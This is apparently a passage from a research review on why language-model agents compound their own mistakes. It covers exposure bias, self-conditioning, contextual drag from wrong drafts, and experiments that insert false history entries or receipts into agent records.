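He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had come to nearly the opposite view. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either human text or its own. Scores for quality and diversity differed by less than 1% between the two, and the gap barely grew as the preceding text went from 20 to 60 words. When the words of the human text were shuffled, the model did 6 to 10% worse on one of these scores but still wrote fairly good sentences, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. However, their scores measure resemblance to real articles, so a fluent paragraph about the wrong author would do well on them. The finding is therefore evidence that exposure bias is small, but weak evidence about self-delusion. The two also differ in principle, since a perfect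 next-word predictor would have no exposure bias but would still give 95% for door A.

Repetition is the third finding. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) studied how repeating a sentence in the context makes the model more likely to produce it again. The effect is stronger for sentences that were likely to begin with, which are the ones a model produces when it always takes the most probable word. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1, and ten repetitions had a large effect in every model tested, whatever its size. It isn't peculiar to text. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) inserted the word "purple" into the output of models that listen and speak at the same time. The more often the word went in, the more often the models said it over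 the next 20 seconds. (A loop also makes each repetition look more probable to the model, which is awkward for any detector that relies on likelihood.)

### What each mechanism predicts after an error

Suppose the coding agent has typed a wrong database address, and that edit is now in its record. Exposure bias predicts that its later actions will get worse, even those unrelated to the address, because the record no longer resembles the training text. Action copying predicts another edit much like the last one, whether or not the address was right. Self-reinforcing repetition predicts that an agent that has written the wrong address three times is more likely to write it again than one that has written it once.

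A less obvious prediction of self-delusion is that the agent may also make mistakes that don't copy its earlier actions. The agent thinks the address is very likely correct, so when the service can't reach its database, it looks for the fault elsewhere. It may rewrite the firewall rules, which it has never touched before, and which would be a sensible thing to do if the address were right.

### Whether feedback corrects the belief

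An obvious objection is that the agent eventually opens door A and learns what is behind it, whatever the model predicted. Ortega and colleagues agree that self-delusion hardly matters when observations are informative enough. If the agent reads a file in the repository that lists the correct address, the address is no longer private knowledge that the agent could imagine the programmer has.

When feedback is weaker, the false evidence from a model's own actions can outweigh it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. An imitator that conditions on its own pull therefore multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by 6. A pull without a payout should divide those odds by 3. The net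 effect is to double them, so the imitator becomes more confident in an arm each time it fails to pay. In one run, the imitator pulled a wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and received five payouts. Another of the three conditioning runs also settled mostly on a wrong arm, while all three runs that treated pulls as interventions ended on the best one. Three runs of each kind are very few, but the arithmetic explains the results.

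Language models seem to treat their own answers as evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or masked. In some trials, they also added advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was masked. In trials without advice, it was overconfident by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the first answer was visible, and by 0.001 when it was masked.

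Plain copying doesn't explain this. In a control task, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed that wrong answer 74.5% of the time. So a visible answer influences the model much more when it is unsure than when it can easily check.

Advice that contradicted the model's first answer also led it to switch, but less often when it could see that answer. It switched in 85.0% of trials with the answer masked and in 39.2% with it visible, so a visible wrong answer is harder to correct through feedback. With the answer masked, the model's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify.

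Agents often receive feedback as error messages. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that recording an error message can make a small model more likely to repeat the failed call. Gumaan gave six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters a fixed set of candidate actions. The probability of the failing call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the record contained the call and its error message. To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no hint of success or failure. The presence of the call's wording alone accounted for 83% of the effect, so most of it was copying rather than a false belief about the world.

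The results of the remedies support this. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect. But deleting the attempt multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because a model that always takes its most probable action will repeat that action in the same context.

Copying of this kind appears to weaken as models grow. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a similar gambling task. A 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action in its context 96% of the time, however small the reward, while a 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. Gumaan's result is therefore a poor guide to how a large agent responds to an error message.

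### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues' remedy resembles DAgger, except that the expert who labels the agent's own runs must know the hidden fact. In the door example, the prize would be behind A only half the times the agent picked A, so the agent would learn that its own picks are not evidence of where the prize is. DAgger adds little for a learner that can already predict the expert exactly, but here the labels are necessary even if the learner can represent any policy and has unlimited recordings.

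Recordings alone can't provide those labels. If the agent picks B where the recorded expert picked A, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with B doesn't help, because the prize was probably behind B in that one. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

An agent that can see how its actions turned out doesn't always need an expert. Douglas and colleagues built a padlock with 15 switches, ten of which had the same correct setting every time while five varied. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so a small transformer learned to expect the lock to open once it had set the last five switches, although it was guessing. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. The model became better at predicting whether its guesses would work,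 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the real outcomes fell from 1.386 to 0.177. It still found the code about as often as before (17.1% against 16.3%).

Ortega and colleagues warn that a model merely relearns its delusions if its text goes back into its training data as though people had written it, so the failure labels matter.

Ordinary fine-tuning data may encourage a model to treat its own past actions as evidence. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Tsui found that typical fine-tuning datasets contain almost no corrections, and that the median example has no "wait", "however" or similar word. In such data, the assistant's statements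 nearly always stand. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples with corrections cut the gap by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, with no further training, cut it by 89%, so the models already had much of the ability to correct the error.

Reinforcement learning also reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. In Schmied and colleagues' experiments, the small model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time after reinforcement learning, down from 70%, when the context held few repetitions. The rate stayed high when there were many.

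### How this differs from trouble with long inputs

Long inputs also cause models to make more mistakes. An agent's record grows as its errors accumulate, so a falling success rate could come from either the length or the errors. A better test keeps the length fixed and changes only how many of the earlier answers are wrong, so that length can't explain any difference in the results. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when more of the earlier answers were wrong, except for models trained by reinforcement learning to think before they answer.

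Another test changes the apparent author of an answer but keeps its wording, so length can't explain any difference that results. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that its first answer came from another model, the answer's influence disappeared. Gemma changed it in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was masked. This doesn't fit the simplest version of self-delusion, in which a model fails to distinguish its own actions from an expert's. Gemma did distinguish its own answer from another model's, but it gave weight to its own, which could not have carried new information, and not to the other model's, which might have. Tsui's comparison changes the apparent author too, but it also moves the error to a different turn, so position may account for part of the gap.

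The kind of mistake also helps distinguish self-delusion from difficulty with long inputs. Difficulty with long inputs should produce scattered errors, such as a forgotten instruction or a misread file, while self-delusion should produce later errors that are consistent with the earlier one, like the firewall rules that would make sense if the address were right.

The most specific prediction is that the agent's own guess should lose its influence if the record contains the expert's otherwise hidden knowledge, even though the record is no shorter. Kumaran and colleagues ran something close to this test by inventing cities and listing 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2% of trials) than when it couldn't (33.2%). This counts against self-delusion as the full explanation, but not decisively, because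 the model answered only 76% of these questions correctly and so evidently couldn't make full use of the list.

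## Experiments that put errors into an agent's history

To test whether an agent's earlier mistakes cause its later ones, researchers put wrong answers into the model's context as part of its history. They keep the rest of the context the same as far as they can and measure how well the model does next.

### A running sum with an edited history

Sinha and colleagues chose a task so simple that neither bad planning nor missing knowledge could explain a failure. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct totals are 88 and then 57. In the main experiments the models had to state the total without writing out any reasoning.

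The experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding them when they had to do only one of these, so the difficulty lay in keeping the total up to date while looking up numbers.

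One mistake usually makes every later total wrong, so a falling share of correct totals would be weak evidence that the models were making new mistakes more often. Sinha and colleagues therefore measured turn accuracy, which measures only whether the model updated its own previous total correctly. If the true total is 57 but the model has said 60, and the next word is worth 10, then 70 counts as correct. Turn accuracy also fell over the run, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

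To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these would be wrong and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. The control was a history with no errors, which showed how much accuracy fell because of length alone.

Both length and errors lowered accuracy. The effect of length shrank as models grew, and three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains earlier errors presented as its own. They suggest that this tendency has the same origin as a model's useful ability to learn from examples in its prompt, since a model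 that is good at continuing a pattern will also continue a pattern of mistakes. That would explain why larger models were still affected by errors in their history.

### What reasoning changed

The result was different for Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were.

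Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken a model's habit of continuing whatever text it sees. The software also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, so the model reasons from scratch each turn. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Earlier answers are easy to ignore in this task because the dictionary and all the words so far are still in the prompt, so a model can work out the total from those alone.

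Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still did worse as the error rate rose. Their earlier reasoning had to stay in the context, because they stopped reasoning when they no longer saw examples of it. The Gemma and Qwen3 tests therefore differ both in how the models were trained and in what remained in the history, and we can't tell which difference mattered.

Telling the models to recheck their previous total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. It did almost nothing for the thinking Qwen3 models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns worked much better. This remedy suits a running sum because the model needs only the last total. It is less suited to a coding task, where an instruction from forty steps ago may still matter.

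Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read annotated records of failed runs from ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and GAIA (questions for a general assistant). They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But nobody edited these histories, and an agent may repeat a search because it has no better idea, whether or not it can see its earlier attempts. The percentages are therefore rough estimates of how common the pattern is among failures, and they don't measure how many of those failures the earlier errors caused.

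### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, give good reason to doubt that reasoning cures self-conditioning in general. If it did, the problem would matter much less for current agents, nearly all of which reason before they act. The study tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles. Each model attempted the problems once with nothing else in its context and once with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. In the second case, the model had instructions to check each provided solution step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then give its own.

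The drafts were real attempts by strong models. For each task, Cheng and colleagues took the three open-weight models that did best without drafts and kept only the problems on which these models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. This left 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and 13 of the 30 from AIME 2025. The table shows percentage accuracy on these subsets, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

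| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | AIME 2025, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

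The drop was typically 10 to 20 percentage points, with a few exceptions. Qwen3-8B, for example, did slightly better with wrong drafts on the HMMT 2024 competition. GPT-5 and the Gemini models lost little, but Cheng and colleagues tested them only on competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B's fall from 51.9% to 17.5% was measured on ten problems that strong models sometimes get wrong. It solved 72.7% of the full AIME 2024 set without drafts, so the loss on an ordinary mixture of problems could be a good deal smaller.

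Cheng and colleagues also removed the instruction to check the draft but left the wrong draft in place. GPT-OSS-20B then scored 41.3% on AIME 2024, so the draft alone caused only about a third of the fall seen with the instruction included. The other two thirds or so came from combining the draft with the instruction. Removing the instruction barely helped Qwen3-32B, which scored 43.8% without it and 41.3% with it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Nemotron-32B did worse without the instruction (39.4% against 49.4%). Wrong drafts clearly do harm, but how much depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

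### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models fail to notice the mistake by using a prompt that called the draft "INCORRECT" several times and told the model not to copy its answer. With this label, Qwen3-32B reached 48.8% on AIME 2024, better than the 41.3% without it but far below the 65.0% it reached with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 43.8% to 25.0%.

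The labels worked much better on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Five of six models scored higher with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft, probably partly because the label rules out one of the options. But such a label also rules out an option on GPQA, and no model scored above its no-draft score there.

The researchers also looked separately at the runs in which the model itself had declared the draft incorrect. In these runs, Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 83.8% when it saw no draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, still well below the 51.9% it scored without a draft. Selecting these runs favours the models, because a model that finds the mistake is likely to understand the problem. GPT-OSS-20B's low score is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model can reject a solution and still do worse for having read it.

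Cheng and colleagues investigated how a rejected draft could still do harm, using the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, using each once. Every solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the arithmetic operations where the branches join. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes (inserting, deleting or relabelling a node) that turns one tree into the other.

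Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the draft proposes (6 − 2) × (4 + 3), which makes 28 instead of 24. The correct solution (6 × 2) + (4 × 3) has a tree of the same shape and differs only in its three operations, so its distance from the draft is three. A solver who had never seen the draft might have found 6 × 4 × (3 − 2), which groups the numbers differently.

On average, models that had seen a wrong draft gave solutions closer to it than models that hadn't. This held even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong, and when the researchers deleted a sentence that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. As the example shows, a solution close to the draft isn't necessarily bad. But the result fits the idea that seeing a draft leads a model to look for a repair near the failed attempt when the right answer may lie elsewhere. The coding agent that guessed a database address could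 go wrong similarly if it kept trying variations of the address when it should have looked for the original in a backup.

### Partial repairs

Cheng and colleagues tried cleaning the draft before the model used it. In the better of their two methods, the model first writes a general strategy without solving the problem, then picks out the steps of the draft that fit the strategy, and finally solves the problem with only those steps of the draft in its context. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B scored 58.4% with this method, about the same as with no draft (57.6%) and far above the 22.7% it scored with the raw draft under the same instructions. But on a code-reasoning test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 49.7% with the method, compared with 61.3% with no draft. The extra passes also at least double the computation needed to run the model.

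They also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with a correct draft and half with a wrong one. The training was meant to teach the model to reuse correct drafts and to start over when it found a mistake. Its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024 but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025, and it became worse at using correct drafts. Without any fine-tuning, the original model reached 41.3% and 46.6% on these two sets when the checking instruction was deleted. Deleting the instruction also beat fine-tuning on the two HMMT sets, so changing the prompt worked better for this model.

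### Repeated wrong answers

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns, where an agent's own mistakes would appear. The user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and the user repeats the question without commenting on the answer. In other trials, the user suggests the wrong answer. The researchers call the result pigeonholing because the context confines the model to a narrow set of answers. The study covers ten models and ten tasks.

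On 43 spatial-reasoning problems, accuracy fell by 37% on average for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when the wrong answers appeared as the assistant's own, and by 39% when they came from the user. On coding problems, the falls were 36% and 45%, respectively. Each model was tested on coding problems it had failed on a first attempt.

Repeated errors did more harm than a single error. On average across six multiple-choice tests, three small open-weight models lost 10 to 42% of their performance with one wrong answer in their history and 24 to 62% with five. The experiment had no control with neutral turns of the same length, but a few short exchanges are unlikely to reduce performance this much through length alone.

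Nam and colleagues also checked which wrong answers the models gave. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that ignored the inserted mistake would choose that option in about a third of its wrong answers. After ten repetitions, the seven models they tested chose it in 75 to 99% of their wrong answers, even though the researchers had picked it at random. This is the result we would expect from action copying. In the running sum, by contrast, a model can't get its next total wrong just by repeating an old wrong number, so it has to make a new mistake.

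Correct answers in a model's history also narrow its choices. For one easy programming puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 different programs in 50 attempts. When its history showed the same correct but clumsy program five times as its own earlier answer, all 50 attempts were identical. So at least part of the effect doesn't depend on the earlier answers being wrong. If a model gives more weight to its context, its performance will depend more on whether that context is correct.

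In the open-weight models, accuracy on a question before the wrong answers appeared was only weakly related to accuracy on it afterwards, so being able to solve a problem gave little protection against the errors.

### Different parts of a task fail differently

A single accuracy figure may not show which part of a task is going wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scores several parts of a 400-step ledger task separately. At each step, the model receives a record with a code, two numbers and a random string. It has to write how many records it has seen, repeat the code in capitals, add the two numbers and copy the string. If the code has appeared before, it must also report a duplicate. The main model was Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, and its own answers, right or wrong, stayed in its context.

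In 20 runs the counter made no errors in 8,000 steps, and repeating the runs on a second machine gave the same result. Errors in handling the current record showed no clear trend. But the hazard for errors in recognising duplicates, meaning the chance of making the first one at a given step, rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. In the late errors, the model either missed codes from 150 or 300 steps back or mistook new codes for old ones. It mistook a new code for an old one once before step 200 and 39 times after. It didn't get worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier.

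Serval then inserted an error into the previously perfect counter. At about step 100, the program added 10 to the number in the model's latest answer and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the counter was still off by exactly 10 when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. When a line with the last correct value preceded each new record, the counter returned to the true value within two steps in all 20 runs.

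This failure differs from self-conditioning because the agent carries an old mistake forward rather than making new ones more often. A model that sees 111 and writes 112 has added one correctly, and turn accuracy in the running sum would count that step as right. The task requires the agent to continue from its own last answer, which is the only place to find the current count. The wrong database address in the configuration file could persist for a similar reason, even if the agent made no further mistakes.

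The repeated reminder also prevented errors caused by irrelevant text. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. It never went wrong when Serval also stated the correct value just before each record. Neutral text of the same length as the reminder didn't help, and the counter went wrong in 19 runs. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs with an error to correct, five never recovered, and another four recovered for at least five steps but later went wrong again.

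The study used one artificial task and one family of models, and the program always had the true count. A real agent would need a reliable source for the current state, such as the file itself.

### Length against error content

The ledger task also provides a small natural test of how history length affects errors. Serval counted duplicate errors only up to the first mistake of any kind, so the history was free of errors at every step counted. The error rate still rose from about 0.1% before step 200 to 1.3% afterwards, and the second machine gave almost the same figures. There were only five late errors on each machine, but they suggest that a long history can cause errors even when everything in it is correct. The results with irrelevant text also suggest this, because the counter was correct until that text disrupted it.

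In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. Nine models kept account balances, tracked a variable or edited a string over 2 to 32 operations. In the natural version, they received one operation per turn and saw the whole history. The compressed version had the same number of turns but carried the current state forward and cut off older history. In the padded version, all the operations arrived in a single message.

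Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in the natural version, 0.50 in the compressed version and 0.67 in the padded version. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context, since the decline was steeper with a shorter context. But the compressed version also removed what the agent had written, which it may have needed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The result is consistent with the finding that a short history helped Gemma 3 12B with the running sum, where the model needed nothing older than the last total.

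The padded version is more informative about errors in the history because it contains no earlier turns for a model to copy from. Success still declined at nearly the same rate as in the natural version, though from a lower starting point. Visible mistakes in earlier turns therefore don't seem necessary for the decline, but a model may have made mistakes in the intermediate steps of a single reply and built on them.

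In another of Mittal's tasks, the agent follows a hidden chain by using a tool to inspect one node at a time, and each node reveals the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two hops, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these success rates don't show how well current agents would do. They included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the largest was DeepSeek-V3.

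Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. The fall is weak evidence that errors make further errors more likely, because Mittal doesn't define accuracy per step and may have counted a step as wrong when it only inherited an earlier mistake. Mittal's description of errors as "absorbing states" from which accuracy never recovers suggests this kind of scoring, which would make accuracy fall even with a constant hazard. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of a first mistake at every step of a 32-step task, and every balance from that mistake on is wrong. The share of correct balances would average 74% over the first eleven steps and 25% over the last eleven. The reported fall would be important evidence of compounding error if each step were scored on its own, as in the running sum.

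*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that extra context makes reasoning models reason for less time and check themselves less often. In one experiment, the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that two models had written with a long input in their context. This narrowed the accuracy gap between long and short contexts. But the reminder worked better when the long input was removed, so even reasoning that starts fresh at each turn may suffer as an agent's history grows.

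### Why reasoning helps in one task and not in another

Qwen3-32B in thinking mode was among the models that ignored a history full of wrong totals. But in the contextual-drag experiments, the same model in the same mode scored 24 percentage points lower on AIME 2024 after reading one wrong draft. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results, and the evidence supports some of these explanations better than others.

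One possible explanation is the instruction to check the draft, which forces the model to study the error, while nothing in the running sum does. But Qwen3-32B did almost as badly without that instruction. Another is that the drafts contain whole arguments, which may be more persuasive than a bare number. That can't be the full explanation either, because Nam and colleagues inserted only bare answers to their spatial-reasoning problems, and accuracy still fell in all three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking. Their limit of 2,048 thinking tokens may have made it harder for that model to start again.

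The best explanation is probably that a model can overcome errors in its history when it can reliably solve the problem without that history. In the running sum, it can add the numbers again. On a competition problem that it solves only two times in three, starting again may well fail, and a plausible wrong solution can influence it more. This agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a visible answer influenced Gemma much more when the model was unsure than when it could easily check. Nam and colleagues' study is evidence against this explanation, because initial ability was only weakly related to later accuracy, but it used small models that hadn't been trained to reason at length. A direct test would add wrong answers to problems of graded difficulty, using the same reasoning model and prompt throughout.

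The claim that reasoning fixes self-conditioning is therefore too broad for agents. It may hold for steps that the agent can easily work out again from the original inputs, but diagnosing why a service won't start is more like the competition problems.

### Whose errors were they?

Most of the inserted errors were not the tested model's own. The wrong totals in the running sum and the shift of 10 in the ledger were artificial. The drafts that GPT-OSS-20B saw for AIME 2024 came from two Nemotron models and Qwen3-32B. They also appeared in the user's message as a solution to examine, so they test whether reasoning models resist bad material, and only indirectly whether they resist their own earlier errors. Nam and colleagues came closest to natural errors in their mathematics and coding tests, where they usually inserted the mistake that the model itself made most often.

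Artificial errors are useful because a model's own mistakes cluster on problems it finds hard, where it would probably fail again even if it couldn't see its earlier mistakes. Inserting errors separates their effect from the difficulty of the problem, so the experiment can test whether seeing an error causes later ones. However, an artificial error may be easier to recognise than a natural one, or stranger, and we don't know which way this shifts the results. The inserted errors also existed only in the text, whereas an agent's real mistakes often change files or databases as well.

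There is some evidence on whether authorship matters, but it is mixed. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B by putting a conflicting wrong answer after the model's own correct working on school mathematics problems. The model followed the wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with 63% when somebody else had written the working, so who wrote it made little difference. When Nam and colleagues asked models about controversial claims, 28% of responses switched sides if the opposite view appeared as the model's earlier answer, and 18% if the user held it. But in their coding tests, the user's mistakes did more damage than those presented as the model's own.

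Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of errors the model had made itself. GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem, then repeatedly solved it again with its previous solution as a draft. Its accuracy declined from one round to the next, while a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew. This is the clearest case here of a model's own output making its later answers worse, although GPT-OSS-20B was also the model most affected by drafts in general.

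A model that recovers from inserted errors may still fail to recover from its own. Nam and colleagues trained three small models by reinforcement learning on prompts that contained artificial errors. The models became much better at ignoring such errors, but they didn't reliably become better at correcting their own answers over several live attempts. A model that ignores an inserted error returns to the accuracy it would have had without it. When the model made the error itself, that accuracy may be low, because whatever caused the error is still present.

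## Experiments that separate the record from the world

After the coding agent guesses a database address incorrectly, the wrong address is in both the transcript of its edit and the configuration file on disk. If its next steps go badly, either could be the cause. Deleting the edit from the transcript doesn't show which one is, because the file stays wrong and the transcript no longer shows why. The experiments on self-conditioning avoided this problem only because their inserted errors had no effects outside the text.

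Correcting the transcript also mixes two effects. If an engineer replaces the wrong address in the transcript with the right one, the agent sees the right address, but also a record of having already entered it. The address might help the agent, but the record might hurt its performance by making it believe the job is done.

Pakhomov and colleagues separated these effects by freezing agents in the middle of a task. They saved the record and the exact state of the environment, then repeatedly restored both, changed one, and let a model continue from there. They call this model the receiver.

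### One correct value, stated in two ways

Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 states from AgentCE-Bench, the benchmark in which agents fill in the squares of a plan. Each state came from about two-thirds of the way through a task, after an agent had entered a wrong value. The researchers left that value in the plan and changed only the record. The receivers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then had 24 steps to continue the task. Recovery was scored as the share of the next few unsolved squares, usually three, that held the right value at the end. In 272 of the states, these squares included the one that the agent had filled in wrongly.

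| Record shown to the receiver | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited history with the wrong action | 50.1% |
| Unedited history plus a note with no information | 50.6% |
| Unedited history plus a truthful note giving the mistake and the right value | 65.8% |
| History rewritten so that the agent appears to have entered the right value | 43.7% |

The empty note had the same length and position as the truthful one, so adding a message doesn't by itself explain the gain of 15.2 percentage points between them. The researchers also padded the unedited and rewritten histories to equal length. Rewriting caused a loss of 6.4 points. Both receivers showed the gain and the loss. Most runs used all 24 steps, but the gap between the two edits had already appeared after six.

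Action copying can't explain the loss. The rewritten history shows the agent entering the right value, so a model that copies its past actions should have done better than with the wrong value. A more plausible explanation is that the receiver uses the record to work out what is left to do, and skips a square that it seems to have filled correctly. But this directly accounts for only 2.3 of the 6.4 points. The other 4.1 came from squares not mentioned in the edit, and Pakhomov and colleagues haven't established why.

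In a further experiment on this question, the record falsely showed one of two squares as correctly filled, and the researchers corrected either that square or the other one in the plan. Harm to the remaining squares fell by 4.6 points more when the corrected square was the one the record showed as correct. This suggests that a mismatch between the record and the plan can disturb work elsewhere in the plan. However, the effect came almost entirely from one of the two squares, usually the later one, and the researchers could not complete the experiment.

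Most of the truthful note's benefit, 11.6 of the 15.2 points, also came from the square it named. In separate runs, the full note raised recovery by 16.5 points over the unedited history, and a note with only the right value raised it by 11.7. A note that only pointed out the wrong value had no clear effect. Software that manages an agent's history seldom knows the right answer, so it couldn't produce most of this gain, but it could easily cause the loss by cleaning up the record of a failed step.

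The two edits differ in more than whether they are true. The note came in a user's message and left the wrong action visible, while the rewrite changed the agent's own action and removed the sign that work remained. Tsui found that models can be better at catching an error in a user's message than in their own, which might favour the note. Testing a false note and a truthful change to the agent's own action would separate these factors, but the experiment included neither.

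Pakhomov and colleagues tested whether the rewriting stops being harmful once the plan is correct too. On the same 319 states, rewriting lowered the score by 5.5 points when the plan was wrong and by 1.6 points after they corrected it, though the 1.6-point drop could be due to chance. The difference of 3.9 points (95% interval 0.6 to 7.2) was in the expected direction, but it didn't clearly exceed the 3-point margin they had set beforehand, and it was clear only for Claude Sonnet 5.

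### True and false receipts

Experiments in AppWorld provide much stronger evidence that the world matters. GPT-5.5 worked on each of 65 tasks until it first successfully changed an application's data, for example by saving an email draft. Pakhomov and colleagues then either kept the success receipt or replaced it with an error message saying that the operation had not taken effect. They independently set the database to its state just before or just after the write. For each task, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued twice from each of the four combinations, for a total of 1,040 runs. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

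| Database | Success receipt | Failure receipt | Effect of the success receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write absent | 28.5% | 45.4% | −16.9 points |
| Write present | 48.9% | 38.5% | +10.4 points |

The same receipt therefore helps or hurts depending on the state of the database. The interaction, or the difference between its two effects, is 10.4 − (−16.9) = 27.3 points (97.5% interval, 14.2 to 41.5). When the receipt was true, the models succeeded about equally often whether the write had happened (48.9%) or not (45.4%), so an unfinished write did little harm as long as the record showed it as unfinished.

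The models' next actions help explain the losses. After a success receipt, they repeated the request in 53% of runs if the write was missing and in 10% if it was there. They therefore often repaired the missing write despite the receipt, but in nearly half of the runs they didn't repeat the request. A false failure receipt could instead lead to duplicate writes. In the 40 tasks where the write added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second row in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. For GPT-5.5 the rates were 19% and 11%, and the difference may not be real.

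Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the test with six more models. The interaction was positive at the 95% level for seven of the eight receivers, and at the 97.5% level for six. It ranged from about 15 to 62 points among the seven. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, at 2.4 points. That model sent the request again in more than half of its runs, whatever the receipt or the database showed. The size of the interaction can't be used to rank the models by how much they trust receipts, because the models also differed widely in how many tasks they could complete.

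Only the failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, so this difference in wording may account for some of the duplicate rows.

A more serious limit for studying self-induced shift is that most receivers continued another model's run. Only GPT-5.5 on AppWorld continued its own. The other receivers saw the history presented as their own earlier actions, but a different model had produced that history and the state of the environment. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how a model acts on a mismatch it inherits, but less direct evidence about how it acts on one it created.

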